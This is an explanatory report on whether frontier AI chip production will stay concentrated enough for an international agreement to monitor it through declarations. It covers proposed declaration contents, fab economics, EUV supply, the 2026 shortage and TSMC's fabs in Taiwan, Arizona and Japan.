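# Will frontier AI chip production stay concentrated in a few declarable sites?

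## What an AI chip production declaration would cover

An AI chip production declaration is a report that a chipmaker would file under an international agreement on artificial intelligence, listing the plants where it makes AI chips and the number of chips they produce. No agreement requires such reports today. The idea comes from researchers who want states to be able to limit, or at least observe, the development of the most powerful AI systems, and who have looked for a part of that work that outsiders can check. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is the best candidate. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public.

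Much of the case for monitoring production depends on the number of makers being small. Companies in several countries are now building plants that could make AI chips, so a scheme designed for a handful of sites may need to cover more by the time states agree on it.

### From wafer to accelerator

A declaration would count AI accelerators, which are processors built to train or run AI models. Each consists of one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Frontier AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series and Google's TPUs, are the accelerators that developers use in large numbers to train or run the most capable models.

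Nvidia designs Blackwell, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Its factories, called fabs, build up the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. The finest layers require EUV lithography, which patterns the wafer with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines.

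Each fab makes chips on a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as TSMC's N3 or Intel's 18A. Sastry and colleagues explain that the number in the name once gave the smallest feature size on the chip but no longer does. The leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production (sustained commercial output), plus the one or two older nodes on which companies still make accelerators. Before volume production, a company runs risk production, which is early, low-volume manufacture while it is still qualifying the process.

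Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the price of a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000. They estimate that each twelve-inch wafer produces dozens of usable accelerator dies, depending on die size and on yield, which is the share of dies that work. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month.

HBM, the stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data, is made in other factories by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All three also make ordinary memory, and HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit, according to The Decoder. A memory plant's total wafer starts are therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators it can supply, and a declaration would have to list HBM separately from other memory.

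At the advanced packaging stage, a plant joins logic and memory into one dense unit. TSMC dominates this stage too, with a method called CoWoS. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Contractors then test the accelerators, mount them in servers and ship the servers to data centres.

### Sites, declarants and host states

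A site is one campus run by one operator, and it counts once however many buildings or construction phases it has. The declarant is the company that must report the site. The host state is the state where the site is located.

The numbers of sites, host states and declarants can change separately. If TSMC adds another fab building to its Arizona campus, none of them changes. If it began making accelerator dies at a campus in Japan, there would be one more site and one more host state but no new declarant. If Intel began making accelerators for outside customers at its own Arizona campus, there would be one more site and one more declarant but no new host state, because the United States would already be on the list. Estimating how much a new fab would add to the burden on inspectors therefore requires knowing who runs it and where it is.

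Taiwan is an awkward case because it hosts most of the world's AI chip production, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this as a precedent and think a similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip plants.

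### What a chipmaker would report

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most practical list of measures. It proposes that the key firms in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier and document each transfer and period of storage, so that every component has a chain of custody. Inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories. They would check that a plant has the capacity its operator claims, that it makes and ships nothing unauthorised, and that the chips have any governance features the agreement requires.

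None of these authors supplies a finished form. Put together, the proposals imply something like this:

| Stage | Main makers | What a declaration could report |
|---|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | TSMC | Location, process nodes, wafer starts, working dies of each design |
| HBM fabrication | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Location, share of wafer starts used for HBM, finished stacks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Location, method, monthly capacity, dies and stacks received, units shipped |
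| Testing and server assembly | Various contractors | Location, units received, rejected and shipped, with destinations |

Location tells inspectors where to go, and the process shows whether a plant could make frontier AI chips at all. Capacity sets a ceiling on what it can make. Output is the figure that matters most, and it is the hardest to check from outside. In outline:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

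As an illustration, suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, 70% of the dies work, and each accelerator needs two. The fab's output is then enough for 210,000 accelerators. If the operator reports a yield of 65% instead, the declared total falls to 195,000, and 15,000 accelerators go undeclared even though every wafer is accounted for. Yield is a closely guarded commercial figure, so inspectors could not easily dispute the lower number.

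Monitoring several stages of production instead of the fab alone would make under-reporting harder. Every accelerator of a given design needs a fixed number of HBM stacks and has to be packaged, so someone who diverted logic dies would also have to divert matching memory and secretly package the two together. Sastry and colleagues mention other checks on under-reporting, such as putting instruments on manufacturing equipment and searching purchasing records for undeclared materials.

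### Why count chips at the source

The alternative is to look for the data centres where the chips end up. Scher and Thiergart think this would fail against a state determined to hide some of them. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate of around 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, most of which do little AI work, so a cluster of that size would not stand out. Developers are also learning to split one training run across distant sites. If twenty hidden clusters could do the work of one large centre at 30% extra cost, a government that wanted to cheat could afford the difference.

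With a count from the factory, inspectors can start from a known number of new chips and ask where each one went. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat ruling out hidden data centres and chip collections as a separate task from checking the declared ones. Production records help with that task, because any chips in a hidden data centre must have been manufactured somewhere.

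A production declaration would not cover chips sold before the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that millions of relevant chips already existed and that nobody was tracking them centrally. States would have to find those chips through sales records, inspections and intelligence work. The older chips matter less each year as newer, faster ones come to provide most of the world's computing power, but each year of unmonitored production adds to the number that states must later find.

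### What the proposals would do with the information

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest. It aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, and the United States and China would lead it. Under Article VI, which covers production, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. The draft requires declaration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips). If monitoring a plant is not feasible, the plant must stop making AI chips until it is.

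The article also sets stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for the chips themselves. Parties could normally sell accelerators to one another, with tracking. A sale of manufacturing equipment, even between parties, would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The authors reason that a chip ages within a few years while a fab can go on producing for many, and they worry about a state that joins, builds up an industry and then withdraws. The Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips.

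Other authors would use similar access for different purposes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes options to monitor for new fabs under construction, inspect fabs to enforce an output cap or a list of authorised designs, and shut down particular fabs, using satellite images and electricity data to verify the shutdown. Sastry and colleagues suggest a milder measure, a registry in which producers and sellers record each transfer of a cutting-edge chip. All of these measures need roughly the same list of plants.

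The length of that list depends partly on drafting. Article VI covers facilities "producing or potentially producing" AI chips and leaves the definition to an annex that nobody has written. A fab that makes only phone processors would be listed on a broad reading, because the same production lines could make accelerators, but not on a narrow one. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, though they think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

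### The concentration premise

The proposals all rely on the fact that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI logic, three companies make nearly all HBM, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues argued from this concentration in early 2024, citing TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, which dominates chip design, and warned that these facts could change. *How to Catch a GPU*, from July 2026, uses the same bottlenecks and adds memory and packaging.

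The claim that AI chip production is concentrated usually comes with a figure of 90%, but sources use that figure for different things. Sastry and colleagues use it for TSMC's 2020 share of the foundry market at nodes of 10 nm and below, which excludes companies that make chips for themselves. Scher and colleagues apply it to the most advanced logic chips used in AI. The notes to Epoch AI's wafer estimates use it for TSMC's share of all advanced-node capacity, including phone chips. None of these is a share of AI computing power, and a company's market share doesn't show how many campuses it runs. Inspectors need a coverage count, which is the smallest number of sites that together make a stated share, such as 95%, of the world's new AI computing power.

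Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that cutting-edge AI chips came from fewer than 20 fabs. According to the draft treaty's notes, from late 2025, most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. That description was reasonable when Blackwell led the market, since Blackwell uses 4NP, a node in TSMC's five-nanometre family.

This still holds for Nvidia. *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026), published in April by the market research firm TrendForce, forecast that Blackwell would rise from 61% to 71% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments this year. But Blackwell's successor, Rubin, uses a version of N3, and TSMC began volume production of Rubin earlier this year, according to Taiwanese press reports relayed by TrendForce. Nvidia's rivals moved to N3 sooner. Google's TPUv7 was already in production on N3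 during 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3 was due to follow in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.

TrendForce forecasts that AI will take 36% of N3 capacity in 2026, while SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder, estimates 86% in 2027. The two firms may not be measuring the same thing, so the size of the increase is doubtful, though its direction is hardly in doubt. TSMC also plans to raise 3 nm capacity at its Tainan site from 100,000 to 160,000 wafers a month, if the Taiwanese report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Explosive AI Chip Demand Pushes TSMC to Boost 3nm Production* is right.

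The list of "two or three plants" is therefore already incomplete. While both chip generations are on sale, a declaration has to cover the plants that make each, and it can drop the older generation's plants only when they stop making accelerators. This adds sites only if TSMC runs the two nodes on different campuses, since a campus with both counts once. An agreement that named a particular node would quickly go out of date.

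### How the premise could fail

The mildest failure of concentration would be a longer list of sites under the same few companies. Inspectors would need more staff and cameras, but they would already know the companies' processes and records. Arms control has handled far longer lists. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production plants. The comparison is loose, because a leading-edge campus is much more complicated than most of those facilities, but ten or twenty extra sites seem unlikely to defeat monitoring on their own.

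New declarants and new host states are harder to accommodate. Each new company brings its own process and trade secrets, and inspectors would have to learn its normal yield before they could trust its output figures. Each new host state is another government that must consent to the agreement and could later withdraw. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely supply chain bottlenecks are to loosen.

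The most damaging possibility is production outside the agreement, because a count of new chips is of little use if it omits a large producer. China is the obvious candidate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has an emerging domestic supply chain with some notable AI chips. China is a founding party in their draft agreement, so its fabs would add sites and declarants to the list. If China did not join, the count would miss the chips those fabs produce.

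A secret fab is a more remote worry. *How to Catch a GPU* says that fabs for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to build covertly. Scher and Thiergart largely agree, although they warn that very capable AI systems might one day find new ways to make chips. A state that refuses inspection could build a fab openly without such a breakthrough. ASML's EUV monopoly might not stop it. Sastry and colleagues cite the view that a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV, at a significant loss of efficiency, and a government that wanted its own supply badly enough might accept that loss.

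## Why so few companies make leading-edge chips, and what now pushes production outward

The concentration that these proposals rely on is fairly recent. In 2001, when 130 nm was the newest process node, more than twenty companies made leading-edge logic chips, among them IBM, AMD, Motorola, Texas Instruments and several Japanese electronics groups. They dropped out over the next two decades, usually when the next node looked likely to cost more than they could earn from it. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to leave the development of new digital processes to foundries. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as GlobalFoundries. In 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its fabs. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018.

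| Node | Volume production from about | Companies making leading-edge logic |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | More than twenty |
| 65 nm | 2006 | About a dozen |
| 28–32 nm | 2010 | Fewer than ten |
| 14–16 nm | 2014 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries; later UMC and SMIC in small volumes |
| 7 nm | 2018 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel with an equivalent process; later SMIC, without EUV |
| 3 nm and 2 nm | 2022 and 2025 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |

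The early counts are approximate because analysts disagree about whether to include companies with one small production line, but the decline is clear enough. The number of memory producers also fell. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and three main ones today.

### What a fab costs and why it must stay full

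A new leading-edge fab costs roughly $30 billion to build, according to *The Reordering To AI/HPC* by the industry analyst Bajarin (2026), and its owner also needs a process that took many years of research to develop. GlobalFoundries, whose annual revenue is around $7 billion, could not fund one without outside money. TSMC can pay for several at once. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a summary and transcript of its October results call. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and has budgeted $60–64 billion for 2026. Part of the increase comes from higher tool prices, as chief executive C.C. Wei acknowledged on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

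Most of a fab's cost is fixed. The machines lose value whether or not they run, so idle time raises the cost of each wafer. Bajarin estimates that a fab loses money when it uses less than 75–80% of its capacity. Even TSMC can fall below that. CNAS puts utilisation of TSMC's 3 nm capacity at around 70% in early 2025, less than a year before the same lines were full.

Demand is hard to forecast because customers who fear a shortage order more than they need. During the pandemic chip shortage, many placed the same order twice, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with spare capacity and large losses. Wei joked in July that each customer tells him the truth, but that their truths don't add up to the truth. He now sends staff to check whether customers are actually building their data centres.

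TSMC's size helps here too. It makes chips for nearly every major designer, so it sees most of the industry's product plans and can often fill a gap left by one customer with another's orders. It is also converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and shifting capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 nodes. A new foundry with one or two customers could do little of this, and much of its fab would stand idle if its main customer cancelled a chip.

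### Why yield favours the largest producer

A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, and a defect at any of them can ruin a die. Engineers raise yield by tracing failed dies to the faulty step and fixing it. A company that processes more wafers has more failures to study, so it finds the causes sooner, and each fix benefits every later wafer on that node.

Large dies suffer most while this is going on. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is roughly

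yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of phone-sized dies of 1 cm² have no defects, against 45% of accelerator dies of 8 cm². With 0.3 defects, the phone chip's yield falls to 74% and the accelerator's to 9%. Accelerator designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so real yields are higher than this, but the disadvantage of a large die on an immature process remains.

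Foundries have therefore done much of their early learning on new nodes by making phone chips. TSMC's N3 began shipping in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs, and SemiAnalysis reports that its first version had yield problems. TSMC then introduced a cheaper version that uses far fewer EUV layers. Most accelerator families moved to N3 only in 2025 and 2026, after Apple and other phone and PC customers had paid for much of the learning. Samsung and Intel can learn on their own phone and PC chips in a similar way. A start-up foundry that began with accelerators would have to learn on the most difficult product.

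TSMC says only that yields on N2, in volume production since the fourth quarter of 2025, are doing well. For A14, planned for volume production in 2028, it reports a yield close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory test circuit. Foundries use such circuits to track progress, but they are far smaller than an accelerator die, so this figure is a poor guide to the yield Nvidia would get.

Bajarin estimates that a node barely breaks even in its first two years, while yields are poor, and earns most of its profit from about the fourth year, when yields have improved and the equipment has lost most of its book value. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to growing shipments of 2 nm (N2) chips. The fall was small because the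 older N3 and N5 nodes brought in 61% of wafer revenue and N2 only 8%. A company selling only chips from a new node would have no older nodes to offset its low early margins.

### An illustration of the cost per good die

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate of any real plant, that two fabs each cost $30 billion and can process 50,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years, the cost of each fab is $6 billion a year. Materials, power and labour add $4,000 per wafer, and each wafer holds 60 dies. One fab runs at full capacity with a mature process, while the other is new, runs at 60% of capacity and has a lower yield.

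| | Full, mature fab | New fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Share of fab cost per wafer | $10,000 | $16,667 |
| Total cost per wafer | $14,000 | $20,667 |
| Yield | 70% | 40% |
| Good dies per wafer | 42 | 24 |
| **Cost per good die** | **$333** | **$861** |

A die from the new fab costs about 2.6 times as much as one from the older fab. Low yield alone would raise the cost per die to $583, and low utilisation alone would raise it to $492. If the older fab's owner had already written off its equipment, that fab's accounting cost per die would fall to about $95.

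This would be enough to keep a newcomer out in a normal market, but it may not be in a shortage. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000, so a customer of the mature fab pays $476 per good die. The new fab would have to charge $385 more per die to break even, or $770 more for an accelerator with two dies. Frontier accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a designer that could not get enough chips would probably pay the difference. It would worry more about whether the chips would arrive on time and perform as well as its competitors'. The foundry's investors would want to know who would buy its wafers once the shortage ended.

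### The supply of EUV machines

Every company that expands at the leading edge needs EUV lithography machines from ASML. These machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and focus it with mirrors because glass would absorb it. ASML and its suppliers spent roughly two decades making this reliable enough for a factory. Nikon and Canon, which compete with ASML in older kinds of lithography, gave up on EUV.

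ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026), or about €240 million each. It shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026. In July, ASML (2026) announced a plan to add 30% in 2027 and said it was studying a further 30% for 2028. If both increases happen, output would reach about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

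A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month on a process with 20 EUV layers has to make a million exposures a month. ASML rates its current EUV machine at 230 wafers an hour. At half that rate, to allow for maintenance and slower settings, the fab would need about twelve machines. The 85 machines planned for 2027 could then equip roughly seven such fabs, and fewer in practice, because memory makers also need EUV machines. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter.

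ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that customers had booked nearly all of the company's EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext (2026). By October, ASML expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, RTTNews reported in *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). A company that decided today to build a leading-edge fab would have to wait for machines behind TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, but these help only companies that already own the machines.

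Still, ASML has no obvious reason to keep newcomers out. Its finance chief told reporters that the planned expansion allows for Terafab, the chip plant that Elon Musk is building in Texas. A newcomer that orders early and can pay will therefore probably get its machines, although the limited supply of EUV machines slows new entrants and caps the growth of the whole industry. Export controls, which bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, are a much firmer barrier.

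### Moving a design to another foundry

Samsung cannot make a chip from design files prepared for TSMC's N3 process, because each foundry has its own transistors and its own spacing rules for wires and components. To switch foundries, the designer has to lay out the chip again, replace ready-made blocks such as memory interfaces with versions for the new process, verify the result, buy a new set of masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and run test chips before ordering in volume.

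Wei said in July that choosing a foundry and ramping up production takes about five years. He has an interest in saying so, and his estimate includes developing a process and building capacity as well as designing the chip. Porting a finished design to a process already in production should take much less time. According to SemiAnalysis, Tesla is having both Samsung and TSMC make its AI5 and AI6 chips, so a customer willing to pay for two versions of a chip can use two foundries.

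Designing a large chip at these nodes costs hundreds of millions of dollars by industry estimates, and porting it to another foundry repeats much of that work. The expense matters less for an accelerator than for most chips. If a port cost $300 million and the designer sold a million accelerators, it would add $300 to each. Delay is a more serious problem. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so a port that took two years would produce an outdated chip. A designer that wants a second foundry has to plan for it from the start and keep engineers working on both versions.

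### The shortage of 2026

For most of the past decade, these costs gave designers good reason to stay with TSMC. In 2026, many designers cannot buy as many TSMC wafers as they want. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output this year and projects 86% for 2027. These figures include the processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators, which may partly explain why the 2026 figure is higher than TrendForce's 36%.

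TSMC's caution helped cause the shortage. CNAS found that TSMC's capital spending was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had already begun. TSMC can't catch up quickly because it has to build more cleanroom space before it can install more machines. SemiAnalysis expects supply to fall short of demand for about two years from March 2026. According to CNAS, customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028 and booked all of a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction started.

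Nobody knows how large the shortfall is. In January, Bajarin estimated it at 20–25% of the wafers customers would buy if they could. Wei said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what TSMC could produce. When an analyst suggested a gap of 30–50% in July, he said only that it was very big. Some of the difference between these estimates must come from customers asking for more than they will take, so Bajarin's figure is probably the safer guide, though he says it may be conservative.

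TSMC could make more AI chips without building a new fab. Phone makers will use about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of them to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, if enough memory and packaging were available. Inspectors would then have more chips to count but no new sites. But if AI does take 86% of N3 in 2027, few phone wafers will be left to move.

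### Second suppliers, Taiwan and government money

Large buyers have wanted an alternative to TSMC for years, if only to bargain over prices. The shortage gives them a more pressing reason. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, according to CNAS. SemiAnalysis thinks such constraints may push customers towards other foundries, and reports that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Customers who choose Intel can also expect goodwill from the US government, which took a stake of about 10% in the company in 2025.

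A blockade of Taiwan or a war there would stop most of the world's production of AI chips. The pandemic chip shortage was milder, yet carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021, often because they lacked chips worth a few dollars. But a single designer gains little from paying more to guard against a crisis that would hit its competitors just as hard, which may be why governments have done more than buyers to move production. A fab in Arizona or Japan reduces the danger even if TSMC owns it, so fear for Taiwan is mainly a reason to add sites and host states, while buyers who want a second supplier need a new company.

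Governments have offered money to both kinds of project. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and a tax credit worth 25% of a fab investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. In the illustration above, a 35% credit would cut the new fab's cost per good die from $861 to about $618, which is still almost twice the mature fab's $333. TSMC receives the same credit when it builds in the United States, and it has also received CHIPS Act grants, as have Intel and Samsung.

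Tariffs on imported chips work in much the same way, by making production in the United States more attractive. TSMC can avoid them by building there, and the US–Taiwan investment agreement encourages it to do so. Producing abroad costs TSMC more, and it expects its newer overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years. With a margin of around 66%, it can bear that more easily than a new company could. Subsidies and tariffs have so far spread production across countries more than across companies.

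### Whether a shortage creates rivals

TSMC is adding capacity to keep business that the shortage might otherwise send to competitors. Wei told analysts in October that the company did not want to leave business to others and that it had nearly 20 fabs under construction, including packaging plants. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* gives the usual number as four or five. TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. It usually stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it has now announced another N3 fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028.

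The history of memory chips supports Wei. Shortages raised prices and led companies to add capacity, often too much. The resulting gluts bankrupted weaker companies, so repeated shortages left the industry with fewer producers. A foundry that starts building now faces a similar danger, because its first wafers would arrive at about the same time as wafers from TSMC's new fabs.

The current shortage could turn out differently if it lasts long enough. ASML's customers expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2028, and Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he does not rule out a dip before then. Chipmakers are also now securing long-term purchase commitments from their customers, which would protect a second supplier from the usual bust. Samsung and Intel already have working fabs and EUV machines, so they can use these years to win orders that TSMC can't fill. A new company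 would need the shortage to last into the next decade, or an owner willing to pay for years of losses.

A rival can also grow without becoming large enough to matter for inspection coverage. Suppose TSMC doubles its output of AI computing power from 100 units to 200 while a competitor goes from nothing to 10. The competitor would have less than 5% of the total, so inspectors could reach 95% coverage without visiting it. TSMC's expansion could still add sites to inspect, since the company is building on several campuses and in more than one country.

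TSMC may eventually run plants that were started to compete with it. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was talking with Terafab about using capacity there, and he insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab involved. The talks may fail, but if they succeed on those terms, the Texas plant would add a site to the list without adding a company that has to declare one.

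## TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan

TSMC makes accelerator logic, or runs a process that could make it, at four campuses: Tainan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan, and Phoenix in Arizona. If its plans hold, Taichung and Kumamoto, Japan, will bring the total to six by the end of 2028. TSMC's other fabs run older processes. For example, the first Kumamoto fab makes 22 and 28 nm chips, and the fab under construction in Dresden will make automotive and industrial chips on nodes no newer than 12 nm.

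The table shows the status of the fabs in October 2026. Most dates come from TSMC's earnings calls, including the October call as transcribed by 张, and most details about individual buildings come from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TSMC builds each large fab in phases, each roughly one factory building.

| Site | Fab | Process | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
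| Tainan | Fab 18, eight phases | N5, N3 | In production | Achieved: 2020 (N5), 2022 (N3) |
| Tainan | First additional N3 fab | N3 | Under construction | Planned: first half of 2027 |
| Tainan | Second additional N3 fab | N3 | Announced | Planned: first half of 2028 |
| Hsinchu | Fab 20, phases 1–2 | N2, A16 | Ramping up | Achieved: N2 from late 2025 |
| Kaohsiung | Fab 22, phase 1 | N2, A16 | Ramping up | Achieved: N2 from late 2025 |
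| Kaohsiung | Fab 22, phases 2–3 | N2, A16 | Equipped | Planned: second half of 2026 |
| Kaohsiung | Fab 22, phase 4 | N2, A16 | Announced | No date |
| Taichung | Fab 25, phase 1 | A14 | Under construction | Planned: 2028 |
| Phoenix | Fab 21, phase 1 | N4 | In production | Achieved: late 2024 |
| Phoenix | Fab 21, phase 2 | N3 | Built, installing equipment | Planned: third quarter of 2027 |
| Phoenix | Fab 21, phases 3–4 | N2, A16 | Under construction | No firm date |
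| Kumamoto | Second fab | N3 | Under construction | Planned: 2028 |

### Tainan

Fab 18 in Tainan matters most to inspectors today. It has four N5 phases and four N3 phases, so it can make dies for both Blackwell and Rubin. According to Taiwanese press reports, its N3 lines can process about 100,000 wafers a month.

N5 and N3 share 85–90% of their tools, and TSMC is converting N5 lines to N3 to meet demand. A declaration that listed four buildings for each node would soon be out of date, although the address would still be correct. TSMC expects its combined N5 and N3 capacity to grow by 25% a year between 2022 and 2027, which would triple it.

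The two additional N3 fabs show how little notice the public may get. TSMC announced the first in April, on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2027. It announced the second in October 2026 for the first half of 2028. Production would therefore begin about nine to twenty months after each announcement. Yet Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, says that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, so TSMC had probably done much of the preparation before it told investors. To provide earlier warning, an agreement would have to require notice when a company breaks ground or orders its lithography machines.

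### The N2 fabs and what follows them

TSMC aims to start N2 production at five fab phases within the node's first year, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Tom's Hardware calls this scale unprecedented. TSMC used two or three phases for early N3 production. Because N2 production is split between two cities, an earthquake or power failure in only one of them would not stop all of it.

TSMC expects N2 capacity in its first year to be 45% higher than that of the first version of N3. Press reports put the N3 figure at about 60,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware infers from them that N2 will reach about 90,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC plans to raise N2 and A16 capacity by 70% a year through 2028. Two years of growth at that rate would increase capacity from 90,000 to about 260,000 wafers a month. This total is only a rough guide because, although the growth rate is TSMC's own target, the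 starting point relies on press reports.

Phone chips will use many of these wafers, but AI companies also want N2. AMD designed the compute dies of its MI450 accelerators for it. A16 is a version of N2 that delivers power through the back of the wafer, and TSMC recommends it for complex, power-hungry chips such as accelerators. TSMC planned to have A16 ready for production in the second half of 2026, though *台積電法說四大焦點* (周佳蓉, 2026) notes that volume will depend on when customers launch their products. Hsinchu and Kaohsiung therefore belong on a declaration now, even if phone chips still take most of their output.

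TSMC is building a new campus for its next node, A14, at Fab 25 in Taichung, central Taiwan, and plans at least four phases there. It expects A14 to enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, with two variants, A13 and A12, following in 2029. Tom's Hardware suggests that a third phase in Hsinchu may also make A14. TSMC prioritizes Taiwan for its newest node because the production engineers need to work closely with the researchers who developed it.

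### Arizona

TSMC's first Phoenix fab entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. It runs N4, a process in the same family as Blackwell's, and Nvidia announced in October 2025 that production of Blackwell wafers had begun there. The United States therefore already hosts frontier AI chip production. TSMC is increasing the fab's capacity by a factor of 1.8 during 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

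TSMC has finished building the second fab and is installing equipment, with N3 production due in the third quarter of 2027. In 2022 it said that the first two fabs together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. That figure predates the current rush to expand, so final capacity may be higher.

Dates for later fabs are much less certain. TSMC broke ground in 2025 on the third fab, which will make 2 nm (N2) and 1.6 nm (A16) chips, according to *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026). 周佳蓉 estimates it could contribute from 2028 at the earliest. TSMC was still applying for permits for a fourth fab in January 2026, but Tom's Hardware later listed it as under construction.

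In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought its planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would probably pay for at least four more fabs, including packaging plants. When analysts asked for a timetable, he said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers.

TSMC has sent a team to Texas but has not decided whether to build there. Its staff told United Daily News (*布局擴大 台積電擬赴德州設晶圓廠*, 2026) that the company has to build its Arizona fabs one after another, so it may need another large site if American demand keeps growing. A TSMC campus in Texas would be a new site in a country that already hosts TSMC fabs.

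### How much production will move overseas

TSMC plans to have about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced nodes in Arizona once the cluster there is complete. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked when that would be, and Wei replied that the company was speeding up but gave no date. The 30% figure predates the $100 billion that TSMC added in July. It also excludes N3 and N4, so it isn't the share of all accelerator wafers that TSMC will make abroad.

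The overseas share of new N3 fabs is larger. Of the four TSMC is adding, two are in Tainan, one is in Arizona and one is in Japan. Across all plant types, Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) counts 13 projects in Taiwan and five or six overseas. But these include packaging plants, and the number of buildings is a poor measure of capacity.

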